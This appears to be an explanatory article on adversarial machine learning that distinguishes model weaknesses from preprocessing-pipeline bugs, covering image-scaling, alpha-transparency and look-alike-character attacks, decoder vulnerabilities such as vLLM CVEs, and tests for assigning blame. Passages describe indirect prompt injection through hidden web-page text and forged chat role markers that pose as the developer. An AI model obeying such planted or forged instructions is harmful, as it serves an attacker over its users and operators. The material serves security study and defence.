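# Model weaknesses and pipeline bugs: how adversarial robustness research tells them apart in deployed machine-learning systems

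## What happens to an input before the model sees it?

A machine-learning model takes in an array of numbers and returns another. Users supply photographs, typed messages or documents, which ordinary software converts into numbers. This software decodes files, resizes images, rewrites text into standard forms and splits it into pieces. Engineers call it the *pipeline*, and the pipeline and the trained model together make up the deployed system.

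Research on adversarial robustness studies how machine-learning systems behave when someone chooses an input to make them fail. Much of this work has attacked the trained model alone by feeding numbers directly into it. Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, observed that most attacks ignored the preprocessing stages. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *The Interplay Between Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems*, instead described an ML system as a model plus pre-processing and whatever else surrounds it. An outsider can usually reach only the system's raw input, such as an uploaded file or typed text. When the system fails, the cause may lie in what the model learned, in a step before the model, or in both.

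### A photograph

Before a 1920×1080-pixel colour photograph stored as a JPEG file reaches an image classifier, a decoder first rebuilds the grid of pixels from the compressed data. JPEG files normally store brightness separately from colour, and the decoder converts these into red, green and blue values between 0 and 255.

The next steps depend on the model. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, specifies them for ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 1,000 categories. The software resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224×224 square, rescales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. Resizing makes this photograph 455 pixels wide, and the crop keeps 224 of them, so about half the width of the picture never reaches the model. A red value of 128 in the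 crop is rescaled to 0.502, then becomes (0.502 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 0.074.

Other models need other recipes, and PyTorch warns its users that no standard way of preprocessing exists. Chat assistants that accept images have their own rules. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* sets out those for the Claude models: the service shrinks an image until it satisfies a limit on its longest edge and a second limit on the number of 28×28-pixel patches needed to cover it, then pads the bottom and right edges up to a multiple of 28. The limits differ between older and newer models. OpenAI gives developers a "detail" setting that controls the preprocessing for its GPT models, with patches of 32×32 pixels. Applied to the same photograph, these rules give quite different results:

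| System and setting | What reaches the model from a 1920×1080 photograph |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | The central 224×224 pixels of a 455×256 reduction |
| Claude, standard resolution | The whole picture at 1456×819, plus padding |
| Claude, high resolution | The whole picture at 1920×1080, plus padding |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | The whole picture at 512×288 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | The whole picture at 1920×1080 |

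Parts of some files never reach the model. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude receives only the first frame of an animation and none of an image's metadata.

### A chat message

Suppose a user types "Where is the café?" into a chat window. The message travels as bytes, which software decodes into characters. Unicode, the international standard for encoding characters, allows é to be written as one character or as a plain e followed by a combining accent. The two look the same on screen but consist of different bytes.

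Text normalization removes such differences by rewriting text into a standard form. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, defines four normalization forms, based on a stricter and a looser definition of when two strings are equivalent. One common form, NFC, turns both spellings of é into the single character. A looser form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as the joined letters "ﬁ" with a plain f and i. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the documentation for a popular open-source text-processing library, lists further optional steps that convert capitals to lower case and strip accents, so that é becomes e. Developers can also leave normalization out.

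The application then inserts the message into a chat template. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. The template joins the list into one string, with markers where each message begins and ends. The developer's instructions and the user's words are therefore in the same string, and only the markers and the wording distinguish them. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but use different markers, and either performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

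Finally, the tokenizer splits the string into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number, its token id. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* describes four steps: normalize the text, split it into word-like units, break those into smaller units with ids, and add any extra tokens the model expects. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a body of text. A common word may become one token and a rare word several. In a toy vocabulary, "café" might become "ca" and "fé", with ids 412 and 9077. Some tokens are reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a user's message.

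In this library, the tokenizer normalizes the text, so normalization happens after the chat template is applied. Another application might clean the text much earlier. The order of the steps matters, and so do small mistakes in joining them. Hugging Face warns that a developer who formats a chat with the template and tokenizes it separately can add the special tokens twice, which hurts the model's performance even without an attacker.

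### The preprocessor, the model and the system

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) write this arrangement as two functions. The preprocessor *t* turns a raw input *x* into the model's input *t(x)*, and the model is *f*. The whole system is *f∘t*, read "f after t", and its output is *f(t(x))*. Published code often has the same division. In Hugging Face's implementation of *CLIP*, a model that matches pictures with captions, the processor object contains the image preprocessing steps and the tokenizer, and the model is a separate object.

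Most preprocessors are not injective, so different raw inputs can produce the same model input. Two photographs that differ only in the margins removed by the crop give ResNet-50 identical numbers. NFC normalization converts both Unicode spellings of "café" to the same string. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, the simplest resizing method, shrinks an image by keeping one pixel from each block and discarding the others. From a row of four pixels with values 10, 200, 30 and 90, it might keep the 10 and the 30, and changing the other two would then not affect the result.

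If *t(x)* = *t(x′)*, then *f(t(x))* = *f(t(x′))* for every deterministic model *f*, however well or badly it was trained. Some changes to a raw input therefore have no effect on the model's output. A person looking at the raw image may also be looking mostly at pixels that the pipeline will discard.

### Attacks and how researchers measure them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model responds wrongly. For a classifier and an input *x* that it labels correctly, the usual definition is

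f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size under some norm, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Work on images often uses the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If an attacker changes three values by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the norm is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. On a 224×224 colour image, shifting every value by one step out of 255 gives a norm of about 1.5.

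For a whole system, the condition becomes f(t(x + δ)) ≠ f(t(x)), with δ measured on the raw input. An attack that works on the model alone can fail on the whole system, because preprocessing may erase δ before it reaches the model. When Khalid and colleagues placed a simple smoothing filter between the attacker's image and an image classifier, all four basic attacks they tested lost much of their effect.

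Whether an attack counts as practical depends on its *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the common levels of knowledge in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system. A black-box attacker has little or none, but may be able to send queries and observe the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Actual usage is looser. Khalid and colleagues, for example, call an attack white-box when the attacker has full access to the trained network, which doesn't specify whether the attacker also knows the pipeline. A useful threat model specifies this. Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit any image and see only the resulting label, has a limited number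 of queries, knows nothing else about the system, and tries to keep the ℓ2 change to the raw image small.

Language models also face attacks that don't require δ to be small. Vassilev and colleagues define *prompt injection* as an attack that exploits how a system joins untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in something the system will read later. For example, a shop might hide a sentence in its web page telling any assistant that summarizes the page to recommend the shop. The pipeline delivers that sentence accurately, and the attack succeeds if the model obeys it.

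The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated limits. For example, if an attacker may change each of 200 photographs by at most 3 in ℓ2 norm, with at most 1,000 queries per photograph, and gets a wrong label for 130 of them, the rate is 65%. Raising either limit will probably raise the rate, so the percentage means little without the limits.

### Model weaknesses, pipeline weaknesses and pipeline bugs

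A *model weakness* is a wrong or unsafe response that comes from what the model learned and remains when the pipeline delivers the input correctly. If a researcher skips the pipeline, gives ResNet-50 a 224×224 picture of a cat with a faint pattern added, and gets the answer "dog", the error can't have come from a step before the model.

A *pipeline weakness* is an exploitable property of a step before the model, whether or not the code contains a mistake. If a website screens uploads with the ResNet-50 recipe, a user can put forbidden material at the far left of a wide photograph, where the crop, working as documented, removes it before classification. Image-scaling attacks exploit resizing, another documented step, by making a picture show different content after it is resized.

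A *pipeline bug* is a pipeline weakness in which the code violates its specification or handles data unsafely. For example, an image decoder might use the width written in a file's header without checking it, and read past the end of the data when that width is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks to cybersecurity taxonomies, so such a bug can endanger an AI system and still fall outside a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

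Who can fix a problem depends on whether it lies in the pipeline or the model. The maintainers of a decoding library can patch the decoder, which benefits every system that installs the patch, whichever model it runs. The operator of the website can replace the crop with a resize that keeps the whole picture, though a classifier trained on crops may then need retesting. Sometimes a customer can remove a step on their own. For example, Anthropic lets developers mark an image so that the service rejects it if it is too large instead of shrinking it, although the setting is meant to keep pixel coordinates accurate, not to serve as a defence. None of these changes would make ResNet-50 classify the altered cat correctly. That requires retraining or a safeguard built around the model, and the results are less certain. Gao and colleagues advised defenders to "fix bugs, not attacks", because a defence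 against one way of exploiting a faulty scaling step leaves the step open to stronger ones. They also conceded that for adversarial examples the field was still fixing attacks.

Preprocessing also affects what a robustness score measures. Sitawarin and colleagues report that a standard black-box attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.7 to fool a ResNet classifier on its own, and 28.5 when a preprocessor such as resizing or compression was applied first. The classifier itself was no more robust in the second case, even though the figure was more than seven times as large. The attack had used its queries on changes that the preprocessor discarded, and attacks designed to account for the preprocessor were effective again.

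The same misreading occurs without an attacker. *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* (2026) examines models that process spectra, which are curves of measured intensity. A common test trains a classifier on spectra prepared in one way, evaluates it on spectra prepared in another, and credits the model's encoder with any accuracy that remains. But some of these preparations only shift or rescale the curve, and the model's normalization step cancels both changes. For example, the toy spectra (2, 4, 6) and (5, 9, 13) become identical once software subtracts each one's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The encoder then receives the same numbers twice, so the test provides no evidence that it learned anything. As a control, the paper proposes comparing the encoder with its normalization step alone.

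Pipelines can also make a model look worse. *PRUE* (2026), a study of models that trace field boundaries in satellite images, notes that training and deployment often use different preprocessing, especially when one organization reuses another's model. It measures a model's sensitivity to this difference by scoring it on the same images with the training preprocessing and with several plausible alternatives, then averaging the absolute differences from the first score. A model that scores 0.80 with its training preprocessing and 0.78, 0.50 and 0.80 with three alternatives has a sensitivity of (0.02 + 0.30 + 0) / 3, or about 0.11.

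*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) took models trained on hospital ultrasound images and tested them on images from a cheap handheld probe. Squeezing each image directly into the required shape gave an average error of 49.45 mm. With the same images and models, letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the leftover space with a blank border, gave 16.59 mm. Direct resizing had flattened the heads along one axis, so the models measured every head as too small. Even the best pipeline in the study left a 6.9-fold gap between the devices that better resizing could not close.

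## By what tests is a failure assigned to the model or to the pipeline?

Researchers have no standard procedure for deciding whether an attack exploited a model or a step before it. Six tests recur in their arguments, usually without names. The tests rely on different evidence, so the same failure can count as a pipeline bug under one test and a model weakness under another.

### Replacing the model

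Suppose a website's classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog after someone has tampered with the file. The *perfect-model test* replaces the classifier with an imagined flawless model, *f\**, which labels every array of numbers as a careful person would label the picture it encodes. Let *x′* be the tampered photograph, *t(x′)* the array the pipeline produces from it, and *y* the label a person gives the photograph. If *f\*(t(x′))* ≠ *y*, even a flawless model would have failed, so the fault can't lie only in what the real classifier learned.

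Sitawarin and colleagues write that adversarial examples "need not exploit the classifier itself". They are referring to the image-scaling attack, in which any accurate classifier labels the full-size picture and the reduced one differently, and both labels are correct.

"Accurate" has to mean accurate on every possible input. A classifier could score 100% on a test set of ordinary photographs and still mislabel a cat photo with a faint pattern added, so a high test score isn't enough to treat a real model as *f\**.

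The perfect-model test gives a yes-or-no answer, so it misses the pipeline's contribution to attacks that the pipeline helps but could not cause on its own. Gao and colleagues used a weak resizing step to hide a perturbation aimed at the classifier, which let them make smaller changes to the raw image. A perfect model would label such an image correctly, so the test attributes the whole failure to the real model. But with a better resizing step, the attacker would have needed a larger change and might have exceeded the limit.

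Researchers can run the same attack against several models. Under this *any-model test*, they assign a failure to the pipeline if the attack works regardless of the model. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as independent of the model, its features and its training data. The attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the size of the reduced image. They add that the attacks would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example, because the reduced image can be a perfect picture of the class the attacker wants.

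The any-model test can go wrong in both directions. Some attacks that work on many models exploit learned weaknesses rather than a fault in preprocessing. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe small "universal" perturbations that cause errors when added to most images and carry over from one network architecture to another.

Conversely, a pipeline attack can fail on some models for reasons unrelated to what they learned. The image classifier VGG19 takes 224×224-pixel images, while Inception V3 takes 299×299. An image built to turn into a picture of a dog when resized to the smaller size will usually not do so at the larger one. A fair test therefore keeps the preprocessing fixed. It should also include models trained on different data, since models trained on the same data may share a weakness.

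### Checking and changing the code

The *specification test*, which is standard in software engineering, checks whether a component behaves as documented and handles data safely. A decoder that reads past the end of a file fails the test, whichever model receives its output. The test doesn't depend on a hypothetical model or a disputed idea of what a person would see, and it identifies what the maintainers need to correct.

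A pipeline step that follows its specification has no bug, but the failure may still come from a pipeline weakness, as image resizing shows. Quiring and colleagues traced image-scaling attacks to the way scaling algorithms combine smoothing with pixel selection, and confirmed the problem in three popular imaging libraries (OpenCV, Pillow and the one built into TensorFlow). Nearest-neighbour scaling, by definition, discards the pixels it doesn't copy, so an attacker can exploit this even when the code follows its specification.

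Under the *repair test*, a failure belongs to the pipeline if a programmer can fix it by changing code, and to the model if someone has to retrain the model. The test is useful because it identifies who must act. For example, Quiring and colleagues' defence against image-scaling attacks cleans the pixels that the scaling algorithm will use, which stops the attack without changing the model. They found the problem tractable because scaling algorithms have a well-defined structure, whereas attacks on learned models are hard to analyse because the models are complex.

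But a fault isn't always in the part of the system where a fix works. *Randomized smoothing*, for example, reduces a model weakness through code wrapped around the classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences against adversarial examples that have proven resilient, and it gives provable guarantees against changes of limited ℓ2 size. However, it lowers accuracy somewhat and typically certifies only part of the test inputs. An operator could also address a pipeline bug through the model, by training a text classifier on messages full of invisible characters instead of deleting the characters.

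Some repairs only appear to work. Gao and colleagues found that four of five defences that blocked image-scaling attacks left the resizing step open to their own attack. A researcher who applies the repair test should therefore test the repaired system against an attacker who knows about the repair.

### Why a learned weakness is not a coding error

A classifier's code can do all its arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong label, because the numbers it multiplies by come from training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that ordinary training leads to such errors because classifiers learn real patterns that help predict the label, but that people can't see and attackers can easily reverse. Earlier work had tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the very large number of input values or by flukes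 in the training data.

They define a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a single number. Let *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let φ(x) be the value of a feature, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

E[y · φ(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful if the average stays at or above γ when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input:

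E[inf y · φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with the infimum taken over the allowed changes δ.

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

In a toy example, two features are always +1 or −1 on ordinary images and match the label 90% of the time, so the average of y · φ(x) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both. One measures the shape of the ears, and an attacker limited to faint changes can push it only 0.2 in the wrong direction, which leaves 0.6. The other measures a barely visible texture, and the same attacker can push it by 1.5, which leaves −0.7, so the texture now points to the wrong class on average.

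Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful on the training data, so it treats the ears and the texture alike. *Adversarial training*, which trains a model on the worst allowed changes to its inputs, discourages the model from relying on the texture.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, they tried to keep only robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave it the original's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test set and substantially resistant to attacks. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead,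 the new classifier was still accurate but had almost no resistance. Both classifiers were trained the same way, so the difference came from the data.

Their other experiment kept only non-robust features. They took an image of a dog, for example, changed it slightly so that an ordinary classifier identified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it did well on the original, correctly labelled test photographs. The small perturbations were the only useful link between the images and their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

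These results make it hard to call the weakness a coding error, because the developers trained the model for accuracy and the texture raises accuracy. The explanation also accounts for the attacks that produce misleading results on the any-model test. If separate models learn similar non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool them all.

Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran constructed some that don't use these features, and a model trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that their findings leave room for other causes. Both sides use "bug" to mean a quirk of the learned function that reflects no useful pattern in the data, not a programming mistake.

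*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that non-robust features predict labels in new data and so can't be mere overfitting. It suggests that people may miss these features because human vision is less acute, or because people can't grasp patterns spread across a whole image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes that adversarial examples arise because a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep apart, so the features interfere with one another. Vassilev and colleagues call non-robust features a possible explanation. All of these accounts place the cause in the trained network, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether a classic adversarial example is a model weakness.

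### Comparing what people see with what the model receives

Under the *perception test*, a failure belongs to the pipeline if the model received something other than what a person saw. An engineer can often check this directly by saving the model's input and displaying it. After an image-scaling attack, for example, the saved picture shows a dog where the person saw something else. Text can differ too. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) shows a translation website counting 31 characters in a sentence where a reader would see 16, because the rest are invisible.

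A person and a model can receive different things from a web page even when the pipeline delivers its contents accurately. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can place instructions for an AI system in parts of a page that visitors can't see. If the model obeys a hidden instruction, it would probably have obeyed a visible one too. The developer could discard invisible text to help against this attack, but the model would be no better at ignoring instructions from strangers.

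What a person sees in an image is also less definite than it may seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance. People can evidently notice some of what misleads a classifier when asked the right question.

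### Swapping one component at a time

The *substitution test* replaces opinions about the cause with a measurement. A researcher changes one component, keeps the others fixed and compares the attack success rates. The table gives invented results for two attacks:

| System | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Original preprocessor, original model | 90% | 80% |
| New preprocessor, original model | 5% | 20% |
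| Original preprocessor, new model | 88% | 15% |

Attack A depends almost entirely on the preprocessor. Attack B needs both the preprocessor and the model. Changing the preprocessor lowers Attack B's success rate by 60 percentage points, and changing the model lowers it by 65. These reductions add up to 125 points, but the attack's success rate was only 80% to begin with, so they can't be read as each component's share of responsibility for the failure.

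The test can mislead if the researcher reuses the old attack inputs. An image built for one scaling algorithm may fail on another that is just as vulnerable to an image built for it. Sitawarin and colleagues likewise found that standard attacks looked weaker with a preprocessor in front of the classifier, until they adapted the attacks to it. The researcher should therefore rebuild the attack after each swap, with the same limits on queries and on the size of the change.

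Outsiders usually can't swap the parts of a commercial service, but they may be able to bypass some of them. Many preprocessing steps are *idempotent*, meaning that applying them twice has the same effect as applying them once, or t(t(x)) = t(x). Sitawarin and colleagues use this property to attack a classifier through its preprocessor, and a tester can use it to diagnose failures. If a service only shrinks pictures to 224×224 pixels, a picture already that size passes through unchanged, and an attack that still works on it doesn't need the resizing step.

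A pipeline may not be idempotent even when each of its steps is. For example, the ResNet-50 recipe enlarges a 224-pixel square to 256 pixels and then crops it again. A tester who knows the recipe can submit a 256-pixel square instead and then needs to account only for the crop.

### Three views of what the attacker is attacking

Pajola and Conti classify attacks by the component they exploit. They describe adversarial machine learning as targeting models, whereas their invisible-character attack exploits the preprocessing and "indexing" of text (its conversion into numbers). They place such attacks in the broader area of application security, which has to assess every part of a program. Their other examples are image-scaling attacks and flaws in machine-learning frameworks that let an attacker take a service down.

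This division makes it easier to send a problem to someone who can fix it, but it is less clear in practice, as their own attack shows. They also describe the attack as evasion, the usual name for changing an input to make a trained model answer wrongly, and its damage appears in the model's predictions. Some text pipelines discard an unfamiliar word, while others replace it with an "unknown" token, whose effect depends on what the model has learned about it.

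Sitawarin and colleagues say that their main departure from earlier work is to count the preprocessing pipeline as part of the system under attack. Outsiders can usually reach only the raw input, so an attack that works only on the model's own input may have little practical value. This is a strong argument for measuring attacks against the whole system, but it is less useful for deciding what to repair, since a 65% success rate on the whole system could come from a weak resizing step, a weak classifier or both. Sitawarin and colleagues also consider the components, as their attack first works out which preprocessor a system uses and then uses that knowledge.

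Gao and colleagues hold that weaknesses interact, so a defender who finds them at several stages should check whether one makes attacks on another stronger. In their experiments, the weak resizing step strengthened attacks on the classifier. Testing each component only against its own usual attack would have missed this interaction.

Their results also suggest that once a repair has removed the interaction between the pipeline and the classifier, an evaluator can study the classifier's remaining weakness largely on its own. Their attack gained no advantage from the resizing step against the fifth defence, which replaces pixels with randomly chosen neighbours before resizing. A decoder crash can be assessed without the model because the attack succeeds before the model runs.

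The disagreement is partly about purpose. Pajola and Conti's division is suited to deciding who should repair what, and the whole-system view to estimating what an attacker can achieve. Gao and colleagues' point matters most for claims that a defence works. The three views also lead to different uses of the same terms. Sitawarin and colleagues count image-scaling attacks as adversarial examples, whereas Quiring and colleagues contrast the two, so a reader can't infer from the term "adversarial example" that an attack exploited a model.

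### Preprocessing in NIST's taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues doesn't settle whether a failure belongs to the model or the pipeline, because it has no category for attacks on preprocessing. It groups attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its output or extracting private data. Its long bibliography includes neither Quiring and colleagues' paper nor the earlier one by Xiao and colleagues that introduced image-scaling attacks. The March 2025 edition is still current, since NIST's page lists it as final and mentions only corrections.

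Two definitions in the report by Vassilev and colleagues seem to classify image-scaling attacks differently. The report defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment, which arguably describes the input in an image-scaling attack. But it defines adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems, and a resizing algorithm is neither statistical nor learned from data. The report leaves more conventional attacks to cybersecurity taxonomies, but image-scaling attacks don't obviously fit there either, since the resizing code may contain no mistake.

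The taxonomy discusses steps between the attacker and the model, but mostly as obstacles to an attack. It describes a technique called *expectation over transformation*, which optimizes an adversarial example over many possible alterations, such as changes of angle, so that it still works after them. It also describes steps that developers can add as defences, such as paraphrasing a user's message or splitting it into different tokens before the model receives it.

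Prompt injection is the main exception. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as adversarial machine learning, although they trace it to how systems assemble their inputs, because instructions and data reach the language model through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The boundary of NIST's taxonomy therefore doesn't match the boundary between model and pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues say that securing AI systems will require methods from both adversarial machine learning and conventional software security, and that some important problems may fall outside both.

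### Five failures under the six tests

The tests agree best on simple cases. If a malformed image file crashes a decoder, the failure belongs to the pipeline under every test that applies, and it counts as a bug under the specification test. The perception test doesn't apply, because the model receives nothing. An image-scaling attack involves no bug under the specification test, but it is a pipeline failure under the other five. A faint pattern added directly to a classifier's input is a model weakness under most tests, though it may not be under the any-model test if the pattern also fools other classifiers.

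Failures caused by look-alike letters are harder to assign. Suppose a moderation model misses an insult because someone replaced a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Unicode deliberately gives the two letters different codes, so software that treats them as different characters is following the standard. A perfect model could still recognize the word if the tokenizer preserves the difference, but it may lack the information to do so if the tokenizer turns every unfamiliar letter into the same "unknown" token. A developer could convert look-alikes to a single form, at some risk of corrupting genuine Russian text, or train the model on altered spellings.

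A user forges a role marker by typing the characters that normally open a system message, which the tokenizer then converts into the reserved token. The model receives the same token id as it would from the developer, so even a perfect model couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The forgery works only on models trained to use that marker, so it looks like a model weakness under the any-model test, but a programmer can fix it by ensuring that user text never produces reserved tokens. If the user then claims in ordinary words to be the developer, and the model acts on the claim, that is a separate attack that exploits a model weakness.

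The table gives the most likely result for each case, assuming that the researcher rebuilds the attack after a substitution.

| Test | Decoder crash | Image-scaling attack | Look-alike letters | Forged role marker | Pixel perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model: would it still fail? | Pipeline | Pipeline | Depends on the tokenizer | Pipeline | Model |
| Any model: does the attack work on all of them? | Pipeline | Pipeline, if the input size is the same | Unclear | Model | Unclear if it transfers |
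| Specification: does a component break it? | Bug | No bug | No bug | Depends on the documentation | No bug |
| Repair: code or retraining? | Pipeline | Pipeline | Either | Pipeline | Mostly model |
| Perception: does the model receive something else? | Does not apply | Pipeline | Pipeline | Pipeline | Model |
| Substitution: which swap stops the attack? | Pipeline | Pipeline | Either | Either | Model |

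## What goes wrong when files and documents are decoded or parsed?

Machine-learning developers rarely write the code that opens a user's file. They build on frameworks, which use third-party libraries to read images, sound and archives. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) found that Caffe depends on 137 libraries, TensorFlow on 97 Python modules and Torch on 48 Lua modules. A flaw in any of them can affect the applications built on the framework.

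### Decoder bugs

Xiao and colleagues found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. None of the 15 was in a trained model, and 11 were in OpenCV, which decodes images for Caffe and Torch.

One of the OpenCV bugs involved BMP, a simple image format. A BMP file can contain a palette of colours, and its header gives the number of colours to read. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette but did not check the number in the header, so a file with a false number could make it write past the end of the reserved memory. Xiao and colleagues used this bug to take control of a computer running a sample Caffe image classifier. Other bugs only stopped the program. For example, a padding function in NumPy, a numerical library, looped forever when it received an empty list, and a crafted sound file could trigger this loop and hang a sound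 classifier.

A decoder bug can also change a prediction. Another fault in the BMP decoder let a file make it write data outside the memory that held the image. Xiao and colleagues say an attacker could use such a bug to overwrite the classifier's answer or make the program skip the model, but they don't report doing either.

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) produced wrong predictions by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and recording the ones that crash it. A wrong prediction doesn't normally crash a program, so they changed OpenCV's face-detection example to crash whenever it found no face. Starting from a portrait, the fuzzer tried 10.1 million variations and produced a valid JPEG that Google Photos displayed clearly but OpenCV decoded incorrectly, so the detector missed the face. The method worked in all five trials.

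The detector's answer guided the search, so the search could have found an ordinary adversarial example. Comparing the two displayed pictures showed that the fault was in the decoding. Stevens and colleagues note that the attack doesn't depend on the learned model.

They also attacked Malheur, a tool that groups malicious programs by their behaviour. A corrupted archive could overwrite Malheur's table of features in memory, including entries for files that other people had submitted. This bug let one file alter how the tool grouped others, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes only the attacker's own input. For the demonstration, they had to switch off the operating system's randomization of memory addresses, a standard protection.

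Similar bugs still occur. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778*, published in February 2026, describes an attack on vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on servers. The attack combined two faults. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned the imaging library's error message to the sender, and the message contained a memory address. This undermined address randomization, reducing the attacker's search from 4 billion guesses to about eight. The attacker could then run commands on the server by sending a video that overflowed memory in a JPEG 2000 image decoder. Red Hat, whose AI products include vLLM, scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity in its own advisory, also titled *CVE-2026-22778*.

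vLLM's maintainers fixed the vulnerability in version 0.14.1, but the overflow was in a decoder that they hadn't written. Stevens and colleagues had raised this problem in 2017, when they asked whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive, the library it used to open archives.

Other failures need no memory corruption. *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that vLLM set no limit on the number of frames in a video, so a single request could exhaust the server's memory. For *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 3,049 vulnerabilities in deep-learning software, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and OpenCV.

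### Transparent pixels

Two programs can also read the same file differently without either of them crashing or corrupting memory. PNG and several other image formats can store a fourth number for each pixel, *alpha*, alongside its red, green and blue values. Alpha runs from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque, and an image viewer uses it to blend the pixel with the background:

displayed value = α × stored value + (1 − α) × background.

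Suppose a black pixel (value 0) has an alpha of 0.5. A web browser with a white background (value 1) shows it as mid-grey (0.5). A program that discards alpha and keeps the stored colour gives the model a black pixel instead.

By choosing alpha separately for each pixel, an attacker can store one picture and display another. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) illustrates this with a 5×5 image that looks like the letter K but reaches the model as a Z. Since alpha can't exceed 1, a pixel on a white background can't look darker than its stored value, so the hidden picture has to be at least as dark as the visible one. Alpha also affects red, green and blue equally, which restricts the attack to grey images or grey areas of colour images.

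In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen examined 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services and found that 98 of the 100 discarded the alpha channel, which stores an image's transparency. They report that their attack images succeeded every time on systems that could open the file format. In one example, ChatGPT read a speed limit as 75 when people saw 20. Earlier papers had described the same weakness. In one of them, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), GPT-4's vision model describes a falling stock chart where a person sees a rising one.

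In these examples, the models describe the stored picture correctly, but the image-loading code discards information that the viewer uses. To fix this, a developer has to decide which viewer the model's input should match, because viewers blend images with different backgrounds. The black pixel with an alpha of 0.5 appears at 0.5 in a browser but at about 0.29 in Preview, the standard Mac viewer, which uses a grey background. The two services that didn't discard alpha blended images with a fixed black or white background, and Xia and Chen fooled them too. For video, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) recommends blending each frame with black, as standard video players do.

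A repair can also miss some files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) reports that vLLM correctly blended images that had a full alpha channel. But a PNG file can also declare particular colours transparent in a field called tRNS, and vLLM converted these files to plain red, green and blue without blending them first, so parts of the picture that should have been invisible could become solid. The entry lists a second problem, which is that vLLM loaded only the first frame of an animation. Anthropic documents the same behaviour for Claude, so whether it is a bug depends on what each system's developers have promised.

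### Photographs turned the wrong way

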